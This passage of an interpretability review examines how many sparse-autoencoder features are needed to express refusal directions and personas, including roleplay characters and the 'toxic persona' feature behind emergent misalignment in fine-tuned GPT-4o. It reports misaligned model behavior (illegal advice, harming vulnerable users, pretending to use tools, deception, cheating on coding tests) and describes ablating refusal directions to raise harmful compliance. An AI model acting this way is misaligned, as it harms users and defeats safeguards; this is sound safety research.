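Mayne and colleagues proposed a different repair, which is to encode the activations with and without the trait separately and subtract the codes afterwards. The SAE then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. Writing z₊ and z₋ for the average codes, and e₊ and e₋ for the average reconstruction errors, the steering vector is exactly

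v = D(z₊ − z₋) + (e₊ − e₋)

On Phi-3 Mini's refusal direction, this method picked the same two features as gradient pursuit, which makes it less likely that the choice was an artifact of the search method.

In 2024, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* used this method to compare two dictionaries for a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, one on web text and the other on conversations with chatbots. The researchers ranked features by how much their average activation differed between harmful and harmless requests. They then kept the top k and refitted the weights, allowing negative values, to match the refusal vector as closely as possible.

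It took more than 32 features from the web-text dictionary to fit the refusal vector better than a single feature from the chat dictionary. The chat features were also easier to interpret. The two with the largest positive weights were active at the end of harmful requests, and the third, with a negative weight, was active at the end of harmless ones.

Removing the direction of just one chat feature from the model's activations also prevented refusals, slightly more effectively than removing the full refusal vector. The number of features needed for refusal therefore depends partly on the SAE's training data. Training data mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model (the version before chat training) with chat data reconstructed the refusal vector better than one trained on the chat model with web text. Similarly, a dictionary trained on role play might describe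 the captain with far fewer features than one trained on web pages.

Subtracting codes does not always produce an approximation of v. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) selects the top K features for a persona and weights them by their average change, but sums their encoder directions instead of their decoder directions. Encoder directions measure how active a feature is, which suits the paper's goal of searching for prompts that activate the persona's features, but their sum need not resemble the persona's dense vector.

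### How close a fit steering needs

A reconstruction can steer well long before it fits well. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, measured both on LLaVA-Next 7B, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. They built 50 steering vectors from random pairs of image categories, each of which should make the model describe one kind of object when it sees another. For each vector they searched a dictionary of about 32,000 features for a sparse combination with positive and negative weights. The search minimized

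loss = (1 − cosine between the sum and v) + λ × (expected number of features used)

Raising λ gives shorter lists of features and worse fits. A good approximation needed fewer than 100 features, and as few as 20 were enough to steer about as well as the original vector. Random vectors were much harder to approximate, so the result was not due only to the size of the dictionary. The model's individual neurons also made a worse dictionary than the SAE features. The lists made sense too, since features with positive weights were active on pictures of the target category and those with negative weights were active on pictures of the original category.

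These counts may not carry over to personas. The vectors represent what is in a picture, and Rajaram and colleagues added them only at the positions where the model processes the image. A persona has to affect every sentence the model writes, on any topic.

Steering refusal in language models also works with a poor approximation of the original vector. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) kept only the largest coordinates of a refusal vector and set the rest to zero, instead of choosing SAE features. The steering effect declined slowly until less than about half of the vector's squared length remained, then dropped sharply. A vector cut to half its squared length in this way has a cosine of 0.71 with the original.

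*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) reports that refusal vectors keep most of their effect when 85 to 96 percent of their coordinates are set to zero. It also reports that refusal vectors extracted in three different ways had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other, but acted through largely the same connections in later layers. A sparse vector whose cosine with the dense vector is only 0.4 could therefore still work.

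The example captain's vector has 20 large shifts and 2,000 small ones. Reaching half of its squared length takes 14 features, while reaching 95 percent takes 1,664. If the threshold for refusal also applied to the captain, 14 features would be enough to steer. But a judge of refusal only checks whether the model refused, while a judge of the captain might also look for barnacles, rope and bad weather, which belong to the small shifts. Using only the 14 largest features might therefore produce a gruff, nautical voice that rarely mentions the sea.

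Measurements on trait vectors point the same way. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared three dense vectors for Llama 3.1 8B with 131,072 features. Their dictionary was a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that learns one set of features for two models, here Llama and Qwen3 8B. The last column follows from the cosines:

| Vector | Highest cosine with any feature | Squared length that feature captures |
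| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophantic | 0.38 | 14% |
| Evil | 0.35 | 12% |
| Hallucinating | 0.26 | 7% |

These cosines are far above the roughly 0.08 expected by chance, but no single feature comes close to replacing a vector. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports even lower maximum cosines, about 0.17, for a toxic persona and a refusing persona.

A combination of features could still produce a trait. Jiralerspong and Bricken took the shared features closest to Llama's sycophantic vector and summed the same features' directions in Qwen, weighting each by the feature's cosine with the Llama vector. Steering Qwen with this sum produced flattery much like Llama's. Cosine weights count overlapping features more than once, so they don't give the best fit, and the behavior persisted despite both this rough reconstruction and the move to another model. However, the comparison consists of example replies,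 so it doesn't measure how much of the effect was lost.

### A dictionary for one contrast

Hiramatsu and colleagues trained an SAE on differences between activations instead of on activations themselves. They used two contrasts: medical answers against general ones, and unsafe responses against safe ones. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the activation at each response token in both sets, and pair each activation from the positive set (medical or unsafe) with the most similar one from the other set.
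2. Subtract each pair. Pairing similar activations is meant to cancel the token's own meaning and leave the difference in context.
3. Train an SAE with only 16 features, of which 4 are active on average, to reconstruct these differences. Its decoder has no constant, so every reconstruction is a sum of feature directions.
4. Steer the model with each feature, have a language model describe the effect, and discard features that are irrelevant, redundant or poorly described.

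This left two to seven features for each contrast, model and layer. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the medical contrast reduced to cell-signaling terms and disease terms. The features also had more consistent effects than the dense vector. A judge named the main concept that steering added to each of 128 replies. In seven of eight settings, these concepts were more alike for the average feature than for the dense vector. The exception was an unsafe vector that already had a narrow effect, mostly introducing cyberattacks. Filtering explains part of the advantage, because the same filter also improved consistency when applied to randomly chosen differences.

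Some features of the unsafe contrast made the model describe a request as illegal or withhold details, the opposite of what an unsafe vector should do. Since this SAE uses only positive weights, the unsafe examples must have contained more of these features than the safe ones, perhaps because they came with more dangerous requests. The full unsafe vector barely increased the models' compliance with harmful requests. After Hiramatsu and colleagues removed a rejection feature's direction from the vector, compliance rose clearly at the earlier of the two layers in both models, but little or not at all at the later layer.

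The experiment shows that a dense vector can contain parts that work against its purpose, and that removing one can change behavior in the expected direction. A captain vector might similarly include the assistant's habit of reassuring the child, if the model kept returning to that habit during the recorded lessons. But a dense vector is still dense after one direction is removed, so the experiment doesn't test whether the few surviving features could replace the vector.

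A short list of features is also less informative when it comes from a small dictionary of this kind. Choosing 5 features from a general dictionary of 65,000 is informative because the dictionary was fixed before anyone chose the captain. With only 16 features, all trained on the captain's own data, the list can't be longer than 16. In the extreme case, a dictionary whose only entry is v reconstructs v perfectly with one feature, but we learn nothing about the captain from that.

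Even the consistency of the features doesn't depend on sparsity. Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the SAE with singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions without requiring sparsity, and got comparable consistency scores. The SAE did find different concepts, and removing its rejection directions had more effect. Unlike singular value decomposition, it also produced finer concepts when given more features. Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition is not unique and misses concepts in the data.

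Training a dictionary on differences could still help answer the general question if the training data covered many characters and left some out. Researchers could train one on the differences between the default assistant and 200 roles, then test how many features it takes to express a captain who was not among them. If a few features were enough, that would show that characters share parts, which a dictionary trained on the captain alone cannot show.

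### Removing noise from a dense vector

A more modest use of SAEs keeps the dense vector and tries to remove irrelevant features from it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, called their version SDCV. They encoded examples with and without a behavior and kept the k features whose average activation changed most. They then rebuilt each activation from those features, added back the SAE's original reconstruction error, and computed a new difference-in-means vector:

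v′ = (sum over the top k features of change × direction) + (e₊ − e₋)

For Llama 3.1 8B, k ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 out of 131,072 features. For Gemma 2 2B, it ranged from 10 to 100 out of 65,536. Even the Gemma vectors don't show that 10 features are enough, because they still include a dense error term containing everything the SAE failed to capture.

With the best k for each behavior, Llama's success rate rose from 16 to 26 percent for sycophancy and from 2 to 10 percent for preferring immediate rewards, but fell from 34 to 32 percent for refusal. Each test had only 50 questions, and choosing the best of four values of k favors the new method. With k fixed in advance, the average change across the six behaviors would have been between −0.7 and +3.7 percentage points. Discarding most features did little harm on average, but the evidence that it helps is weak.

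SAE-RSV, from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, uses the features' labels as well as their activations. The researchers built dense vectors for Llama 3 8B from only 50 pairs of examples per behavior. A language model then read the label of every feature that was more active on the positive examples and judged whether it was relevant. On average, 104 features were irrelevant and 7.6 were relevant. SAE-RSV subtracts the irrelevant features from the dense vector and adds about 10 others whose labels suggest that the small dataset missed them. Average success rates over five behaviors were:

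| Steering vector | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 37.6% |
| Dense | 45.6% |
| Dense, irrelevant features subtracted | 49.2% |
| Dense, missing features added | 52.8% |
| Dense, both changes | 56.4% |

Adding about 10 features helped twice as much as subtracting 104. For each of the five behaviors, the combined gain is exactly the sum of the two separate gains, which is surprisingly regular for tests of 50 questions each. Wang and colleagues tuned the strengths separately for each behavior, which may explain some of the improvement.

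They conclude that emphasizing 15 to 20 relevant features typically works best. The final vector still includes the dense vector, so it remains unclear whether those features would be enough alone.

The gain from added features also shows a limit of the reconstruction test. A dense vector from 50 examples is only an estimate of the behavior, so a perfect reconstruction would copy its noise and omit whatever the examples missed. A short list of features can steer better than the dense vector partly because it fits that vector less closely.

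Deciding what counts as noise is harder for a persona than for a single behavior. For the preference for immediate rewards, the features Wang and colleagues considered irrelevant included expressions of gratitude, apologies and references to authority. For a captain, these could be part of his voice. A filter that kept only features labeled as related to ships or gruffness might discard those that affect how, or whether, he apologizes.

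## Features active when a model plays a character

Researchers can have a model play a character and record which features are active, instead of decomposing a dense vector. Danilov and colleagues did this for four characters in Gemma 3 4B. Their results imply about 50 to 100 relevant features per character at each of three layers. They did not test whether adding those features together would produce the character.

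### How the filters work

The study uses 42,500 prompts, each with a 50-token continuation by the model. In 7,500, the default Assistant answers an everyday message. In another 30,000, a system prompt such as "You are a dog named Poppy" has the model answer as one of four characters: Poppy; Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; or an assembly robot. In the last 5,000, the model writes a story. Every user message or story character expresses one of 25 emotions, because Danilov and colleagues expected emotional exchanges to bring out the differences between speakers.

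They recorded features only at tokens where they expected information about the speaker to collect. These were the five tokens between the user's turn and the model's, the word "you" in the user's message, and the word "I" in the reply. This gave 11,755 active features at layer 9, 31,357 at layer 17 and 26,364 at layer 22, from dictionaries of about 65,000. Four filters then shortened the lists:

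1. Frequency: keep a feature if it is active in at least 40 percent of samples at one of the tokens between turns, or in 60 percent at a pronoun. The pronoun threshold is higher because a pronoun can occur several times in one sample.
2. Contrast: discard a feature that is about equally common in all six categories (the Assistant, the four characters and stories). The measure is normalized entropy, which is 1 when the frequencies are equal, and the cutoff is 0.95.
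3. Wording: change "You are" to "Respond as", or rephrase the request for a story, and keep the feature if it is still active in at least 40 percent of samples. This filter does not apply to the pronoun tokens.
4. Effect: add and subtract the feature's direction at twice its peak activation while the model answers 12 test prompts. These cover three settings (Assistant, roleplay and story), which with two steering directions makes six groups of 12 outputs. Keep the feature if a judge model finds the same effect in at least 10 of the 12 outputs in two or more groups.

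After all four filters, 108, 225 and 196 features remained at the three layers, less than 1 percent of the original number at each.

There are good reasons to filter this strictly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features that seemed to distinguish reasoning from other text at layer 22 of the same model, and found that the vast majority responded to particular tokens or short stretches of context. But a filter that keeps only features that differ clearly between speakers also removes features that might be needed to represent a character fully.

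The frequency filter removes features for occasional content. In the earlier example, the captain had 20 features active on 40 percent of his tokens and 2,000 active on 1 percent. If those rates also held at the recorded positions, the filter would keep the 20 and discard the 2,000, including all those related to barnacles, rope and bad weather.

The contrast filter discards features that differ between characters only in degree. A feature active in all of Poppy's samples and in 40 percent of everyone else's has an entropy of 0.954, so the filter discards it. The filter also ignores how strongly a feature is active. If a gruffness feature were slightly active for every speaker and five times as strong for the captain, its frequencies would be equal and the filter would discard it. The effect filter can miss features that have little effect alone but matter in combination.

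The filters also let some doubtful features through. Changing "You are" to "Respond as" leaves the word "dog" in the prompt, so a "dog" feature might respond to that word whether or not the model is playing a dog. The effect filter is also easy to pass. When Danilov and colleagues applied it to 50 random directions per layer, 72, 60 and 40 percent passed at the three layers. Between 69 and 85 percent of the random directions that passed had no clear effect across most settings, compared with 21 to 26 percent of the real features. The kind of effect is therefore better evidence than the presence of an effect.

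The 40 percent threshold is a guess. It is based on the assumption, drawn from measurements of other dictionaries, that an SAE typically splits one underlying feature into two or three. Danilov and colleagues describe the threshold as a share of all samples, but they must have applied it within categories, because they kept one feature that is active only in stories, which make up 12 percent of the data.

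### What makes up Poppy

Danilov and colleagues sorted most of the remaining features by what steering with them did. The four classes that matter most for characters are:

| Class | Effect of steering | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrative | Makes text more vivid and literary | 27 | 35 | 30 |
| Tone | Changes the manner of speech | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Concept | Brings in a subject | 2 | 24 | 42 |
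| Assistant-inducing | Brings out the Assistant's habits or identity | 8 | 5 | 2 |

About half of the features fall outside these classes. They affect grammar, punctuation or paragraphing, reflect the dataset's emotions, or have no clear effect.

Tone and Concept features do most to distinguish the characters. For Poppy the dog, the study lists 36 of them:

| Layer | Concept | Tone | Most specific to Poppy |
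| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | Dog, childlike |
| 17 | 6 | 13 | Dog, melancholic, childlike, young child |
| 22 | 10 | 5 | Heavy sensory detail, nervous tics, cuteness, fidgeting |

The list recognizably describes an excitable talking dog, but only 20 of the 36 features have more than half of their average activation in Poppy's samples. A few, such as "enthusiastic" at layer 17, have about a fifth there, close to an even split among the speakers. The label "melancholic" is surprising because Poppy's published replies are exuberant, although they all answer joyful messages. The labels come from steering at high strength, and a feature may have a different effect at its usual strength.

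Features from Poppy's list also tend to affect other speakers. Of all Tone features, 100 percent had a consistent effect on the default Assistant at layer 9, and 94 percent did at layers 17 and 22. For Concept features, the figures were 100 percent at layer 9, 92 percent at layer 17 and 71 percent at layer 22. The layer 9 figures cover only seven features. Danilov and colleagues counted an effect as consistent if it appeared in more than 10 of 12 outputs when they either added or subtracted the feature. These results show that the features aren't tied to one character, but not that their effects are equally strong in each.

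With a "childlike" feature, the Assistant introduced itself as "a really big helper, like a super smart robot", while an elven archivist called Lyra gained a very long nose and a robe covered in tiny pictures. Both kept their identities but spoke differently. With a "body parts" feature, the Assistant compared itself to part of a torso, and Lyra said she was born to "the wrists of the hips". At this strength, a Concept feature can add words to a character's speech without turning the character into something those words would describe.

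### Features that all the speakers share

Danilov and colleagues compare five speakers, the Assistant and four characters. They count a feature as present for a speaker if its average activation for that speaker is at least half its highest average among the five. By this rule, all five speakers share 24 features at layer 9, 20 at layer 17 and 9 at layer 22. Each speaker has about 60 features at layer 9, 79 to 104 at layer 17 and 51 to 69 at layer 22. The shared features therefore fall from about 40 percent of a speaker's features at layer 9 to about 15 percent at layer 22.

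This favors a sparse description, because features equally active for a character and the Assistant cancel out of the character's difference-in-means vector. But shared features do not always cancel, because the rule counts a feature as shared even when it is twice as active for one speaker as for another.

Danilov and colleagues go further and argue that roleplay characters keep a core of the Assistant. A feature that makes the model comfort and validate the user was active in at least 99.5 percent of samples for every speaker, but in no stories. A feature for being an AI was active in 47 percent of Poppy's samples and 99 percent of the robot's. *The Assistant in Disguise*, the team's summary of the work, pools the features for the Assistant's traits and identity, which were active on average in 83 percent of Assistant samples, 51 percent of roleplay samples and 2 percent of stories.

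The difference between roleplay and stories may have a simpler explanation. The Assistant and the roleplay characters were all answering a user's emotional message, whereas a request for a story contains nobody to comfort. The stories also had different characters, so the study doesn't compare Poppy as a role with Poppy in a story. If the comforting feature were active when the model wrote a story in which Poppy consoles an upset owner, that would suggest the feature represents consoling someone, whoever is speaking.

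The feature for answering as an AI also shows that a character's similarity to the Assistant depends on which features one compares. By Tone and Concept features, Jane the teacher was closest to the Assistant at layers 17 and 22, and the robot was furthest from it at layer 22. But the features that bring out the Assistant were most active when the model played the robot. A single similarity score would not show that the Assistant speaks somewhat like a teacher while describing itself more as a machine would.

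A feature can be active when the model writes as a particular speaker without causing the model to write as that speaker. One layer 9 feature was active in every story and never for the Assistant or the characters. But adding it made the model stop telling the story and explain, in the Assistant's voice, how the story should be written. Someone who built a storyteller from the features most specific to stories would therefore include a feature that interrupts the storytelling.

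### Immersive Simulation Mode

Some features affect how fully the model takes on a character, whichever character it is. Danilov and colleagues found two at layer 9, numbered 4360 and 133, that separate speaking as a character from describing one at a distance. They call the immersed state Immersive Simulation Mode. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each feature was active on at least one token:

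| Speaker or task | Feature 4360 | Feature 133 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default Assistant | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Jamy | 100 | 100 |
| Jane | 98.3 | 45.0 |
| Robot | 90.8 | 97.5 |
| Poppy | 96.7 | 100 |
| Story on request | 100 | 100 |
| Continuation of a given story | 20.5 | 100 |

Feature 4360 is active on only 1 to 3 percent of tokens, mostly just before the reply begins, and is rarely active when the model continues an existing story. It seems to start the immersed style. Feature 133 is active on 21 to 43 percent of tokens and stays active through stretches of the character's speech.

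Without steering, Lyra adjusts her spectacles, smooths her velvet robe and greets the visitor at length. When the researchers subtracted feature 133, she still introduced herself as Lyra, the archivist, and said it was an honor to have the visitor, but she did nothing else to act out the character. Subtracting both features had the strongest effect. Adding feature 133 to the Assistant produced literary, partly incoherent prose about sunlight and a rippling screen, with no particular character. These two features therefore control something that many personas need, but the persona itself has to come from other features or the prompt.

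The mode can also appear when nobody has asked the model to play a character. Among Assistant samples, feature 133 was active most often when users expressed stress (23 percent) or anger (16 percent). In one case, a user playfully addressed the Assistant as a "wise digital oracle", and it replied with stage directions about adjusting its digital spectacles. Danilov and colleagues suggest this is a feature-level counterpart of drift along the Assistant Axis.

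They then ran 24 ten-turn conversations per model, half of them emotional. In Gemma, feature 133 was active from the first emotional turn and averaged 72 percent of its usual roleplay level. The researchers had chosen the opening messages because they activated this feature in Gemma, which partly explains the immediate response. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding feature was inactive at first and reached roleplay level by the fourth turn. Both features stayed nearly inactive in neutral conversations. Recording features from short replies, like the 50-token ones in the main dataset, may therefore miss features that become active later in a conversation.

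### Nobody added the features together

The study doesn't report any attempt to rebuild a character from its features. The only experiment that steered the model with more than one feature at once combined the two immersion features. The obvious experiment would add Poppy's 19 Tone and Concept features to the default Assistant at layer 17, each at its average strength for Poppy. A judge would then check whether the model calls itself a dog, keeps doing so on new subjects, and does so more than when 19 unrelated features are added instead. Adding all 19 at the strength used for labeling would probably garble the text, since even one feature at that strength can.

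*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) gives some idea of whether the effects would add up, though it tested simpler tasks, such as copying and making verbs agree with subjects. The study used three models, including Gemma 3 4B at layer 22. For each prompt, it removed different subsets of the 16 most active features and tried to predict the change in the model's output from the features' separate effects. The predicted and actual rankings of the subsets had an average correlation of 0.978. Including interactions between pairs of features raised it to 0.996 and improved the prediction in all 18 combinations of model and task.

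Predicting the effect of added directions was harder. When Ma, Mei and Sala combined steering directions on a test of general knowledge, predictions based on each direction's separate effect had a correlation of only 0.59 with the actual effects. Including pairwise terms raised it to 0.78. Building Poppy from the Assistant is closer to this steering experiment than to removing active features, because it means adding features that aren't normally active in the Assistant.

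### The same pattern in Llama

Danilov and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B with independently trained SAEs of about 131,000 features. The same thresholds left 274, 314 and 417 features at layers 7, 15 and 23. The number of features shared by all five speakers again fell with depth, from 45 to 17 to 10. A single feature at layer 15 separated immersed from detached speech even more cleanly than Gemma's two. It was active in none of the Assistant samples, at least 99.8 percent of each character's samples, and all of the requested stories.

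The qualitative pattern therefore isn't specific to one model or dictionary, but Llama's feature counts were 1.4 to 2.5 times as high as Gemma's. Llama's dictionary is twice as large, so feature splitting could explain part of the difference, although the models and the training of their SAEs also differ.

### Why studies report different numbers

Even within one study, the number of features in a persona depends on the counting rule. At layer 17 of Gemma, all of these are possible answers:

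| What is counted | Features |
| --- | --- |
| Everything active at the recorded tokens | 31,357 |
| Features left after the filters | 225 |
| Of these, features present for any one speaker | 79 to 104 |
| Tone and Concept features listed for Poppy | 19 |
| Of these, features with more than half their activation in Poppy | 9 |

Murugan's 2025 workshop paper, *Persona Subgraphs*, reports much longer lists, with 620 to 1,369 "signature features" for each of eight personas in Gemma 2 2B, mostly in layers 21 to 24. Pooling layers explains at least part of the difference from Danilov and colleagues' counts. Murugan's totals would average 24 to 53 features per layer if spread over all 26 layers, or 155 to 342 if they were all in the four layers where they concentrate. The 50 to 100 features per speaker in Gemma 3 4B fall between these extremes. Pooling can also count the same concept more than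 once, as it would with Poppy's "dog" features at layers 9 and 17.

The selection method also affects which features are included. Murugan used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a particular output. Researchers can rank features by these estimates, but they have to choose a cutoff. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applied a related method to SAEs at 26 layers and found that 10,700 to 31,100 features per example had a nonzero score. Keeping the top 1 percent would leave 107 to 311 features, and the top 10 percent would leave 1,070 to 3,110. A ranking for one output can include features that matter only for that output, unlike a rule that requires a feature to be active in 40 percent of samples.

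The overlap figures are also hard to compare. Murugan reports that personas share 21.3 percent of their features on average, measured as the number in both lists divided by the number in at least one. For two lists of 1,000 features, that means about 350 in common, or 35 percent of each list. Danilov and colleagues' 20 shared features at layer 17 are 9 percent of the 225. This lower figure doesn't show that their characters are more distinct, because it counts only features shared by all five speakers, after a filter had removed those common to every category.

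Murugan also reports that amplifying persona-specific features reliably changes the model's output, which is evidence that these features play a causal role. But if producing a persona takes hundreds of features, the combination is sparse only relative to the whole dictionary. A list of 1,369 features is more than half as long as the 2,304-dimensional dense vector it would replace.

Demir (2026) compared roles without a cutoff, using their full profiles over about 65,000 features at layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B. The main axis of variation ran from assistant-like roles to theatrical ones, as Lu and colleagues had found with dense activations. A full profile preserves the differences of degree that Danilov and colleagues' contrast filter removes, but it does not show how few features would be enough to describe a role.

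At the other extreme, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a persona that one feature could partly evoke. The researchers told Claude Haiku 3.5 that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model said it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks, although it answers correctly without the persona. Tracing this one reply revealed a feature for a child speaking and another for the Assistant playing a role. Steering with the child-speaking feature at three times its strength, with no persona in the prompt, made the model answer "I'm 5 years old!" when asked its age. The feature may have cued knowledge of children stored elsewhere in the model, as a single seafaring feature might cue the captain persona. The preschooler persona's failure to answer also depended on a separate feature for hard problems. When the question was the square root of 25, that feature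 was inactive and the model answered in the same persona.

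## Features that shift when fine-tuning changes character

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, can change the model's character in every conversation, not just one as a prompt does. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that Betley and colleagues discovered in OpenAI's GPT-4o after fine-tuning it on 6,000 insecure programming answers. Researchers can run a model on the same prompts before and after such training and compare which features are active, a method called model diffing. If a few features account for the new character, at least one persona can be expressed as a sparse combination of features.

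### From 2.1 million features to ten

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with many kinds of data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. The errors were obvious in some datasets and subtle in others. After such training, a model asked how to make money quickly might suggest selling counterfeit goods.

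To find out what had changed inside the models, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, of which 64 were active per token. They had trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. The search had four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that can bring out misaligned replies, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. Average each feature's activation over the tokens, leaving out the system message.
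2. Rank the features by how much their activation rose, averaged over nine misaligned models. Each feature's number is its rank, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest increase.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features, one at a time, and keep the 40 that make it most misaligned.
4. For each of the 40, find the highest strength at which no more than 10 percent of replies are incoherent. Keep the ten features with the strongest effect.

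Feature #10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest effect. Most of the others concern sarcasm or fiction, including sarcastic advice (#89), satire (#31) and sarcasm in fiction (#55). Nine features had a larger rise in activation than #10, but none of them made the final list, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on behavior.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, found a better way to choose candidate features. For each feature, they measured how far the activation lay from its average along the feature's direction, then multiplied this by how quickly a given reply became more probable as the activation moved in that direction. They did this for a misaligned reply and an aligned reply to the same prompt and took the difference. The top 100 features by this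 measure included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 by activation change, so Wang and colleagues' ten features may not be the most influential in the dictionary.

### The toxic persona feature

The toxic persona feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text and on jailbreaks in chats, especially those that tell the model to adopt a character with no rules. Steering GPT-4o with this feature produced a comically evil speaker and raised the misalignment score from 0 to 57 percent, compared with 56 to 71 percent for eight models trained on bad advice. Subtracting the feature's direction from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

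The feature's activation also rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, across code and eight fields of advice. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the feature became more active with only 5 percent bad data, while the model's misalignment score on the 44 prompts was still 0 percent, so a developer could use the feature as an early warning.

The separation did not hold for every kind of training. A GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tests had a more active toxic persona feature but a misalignment score of zero, though it was more deceptive on other tests. Models trained on human-written answers sometimes gave misaligned and rather garbled replies, but the feature was not very active in these models.

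In another experiment, steering GPT-4o with this feature before any fine-tuning made the wrong answers in the bad-advice datasets more likely. This suggests why training would strengthen the feature. Strengthening a character the model already has is one way to fit the new data, and the character's other habits come with it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

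### A villain who gets his facts right

The overall score hides large differences in behavior. Wang and colleagues also tested the steered and fine-tuned models on 179 prompts covering a wider range of bad behavior. The table gives some of the scores in percent, and its fourth column takes the highest score that any of the ten features reached on each row:

| Behavior | Toxic persona (#10) | Satire (#31) | Best of ten features | Eight bad-advice models | Insecure-code model |
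| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall misalignment | 57 | 38 | 57 | 56–71 | 20 |
| Illegal recommendations | 54 | 43 | 78 | 83–96 | 14 |
| Harming vulnerable users | 34 | 59 | 69 | 85–92 | 22 |
| Pretending to use tools | 6 | 33 | 35 | 57–81 | 5 |
| Factual incorrectness | 0 | 22 | 22 | 61–92 | 12 |
| Satirical or absurd answers | 1 | 39 | 59 | 0–14 | 2 |

No single feature reproduces the behavioral profile of any fine-tuned model. The toxic persona feature makes the model act like a villain but leaves its facts correct, whereas training on bad advice makes it an adviser that is usually wrong. The satire feature causes more factual errors, but it also makes 39 percent of answers satirical or absurd, and the fine-tuned models rarely give such answers.

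Part of this gap may have little to do with character. The bad-advice models were trained on wrong answers, so their factual errors are partly a direct result of that training. The insecure-code model was not trained on such answers, and a single feature could match its 12 percent error rate. But the bad-advice models also did more harm to vulnerable users than any feature produced, although most of them were trained on subjects such as mathematics, science or cars.

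A combination of features might fit better, but Wang and colleagues did not test one. They steered with one feature at a time in both the main experiments and the appendices. As a rough estimate of a combination's effect, the ten features' separate rates of factual incorrectness add up to 65 percent, which is lower than the rate in seven of the eight bad-advice models. Reaching even 65 percent would require all ten effects to add at full strength, and steering with each feature alone already brought the model near the limit of coherence. However, the separate scores cannot rule out that the features would reinforce one another.

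In other models too, a matching overall score is weak evidence of matching character. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and measured eight behaviors, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They scored each change as a share of the largest possible increase. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the usual eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Deception accounted for most of the largest differences.

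The ten features help describe how the fine-tuned models differ. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate the two features for satire and sarcasm in fiction, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. The models trained on obvious errors also gave more satirical answers. A short list of features can thus indicate which way a character has changed, even if steering with any one of them does not recreate that character.

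### Features that training turns down

Fine-tuning also makes some features less active. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Dupré la Tour examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. He steered the misaligned models with each one to see whether restoring it would reverse the misalignment. Many of the ten most effective features concerned answering questions or giving practical advice.

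The feature whose activation fell most was also the most effective at correcting the models. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 percent in every misaligned model, whereas each of the other effective features made the text less coherent. Dupré la Tour calls it the "assistant persona" feature because it is the dictionary's most active feature on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply. Adding its direction makes answers clear, neutral and practical, and subtracting it makes them abstract and whimsical.

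Adding the toxic persona feature makes the original model misaligned, and subtracting it corrects a misaligned model. Restoring many of the assistant features also corrects a misaligned model, but removing them from the original model does little to make it malicious. Dupré la Tour therefore describes the misaligned persona features as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it.

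A simple rule can produce this asymmetry. Let v be the strength of the villain and a the strength of the assistant, neither of which can fall below zero. Suppose the model speaks as the villain only when v is greater than a:

| Model | Change | v | a | Villain speaks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | None | 0 | 1 | No |
| Original | Remove the assistant | 0 | 0 | No |
| Original | Add the villain | 2 | 1 | Yes |
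| Fine-tuned | None | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned | Remove the villain | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Fine-tuned | Restore the assistant | 1 | 1.5 | No |

Removing the assistant feature from the original model doesn't produce the villain, because no active villain feature takes its place. The rule also predicts that the composition test will fail. In the original model, neither removing the assistant feature nor adding the villain feature at strength 0.5 should affect malice on its own, but doing both should produce the villain. Nobody has reported this experiment with the real features.

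How the features were chosen may exaggerate the asymmetry. The OpenAI researchers chose the misaligned persona features for how strongly they made the original model misaligned, and the assistant features for how well they realigned the misaligned models, so each group looks best at the task used to select it.

Dupré la Tour speculates that adopting any new persona involves suppressing the default one. If so, a combination of features that represents the captain would need negative weights for some of the assistant's features. The number of negative weights may depend on whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned to play him, because the prompted characters that Danilov and colleagues studied kept many of the assistant's features.

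### Replications in open models

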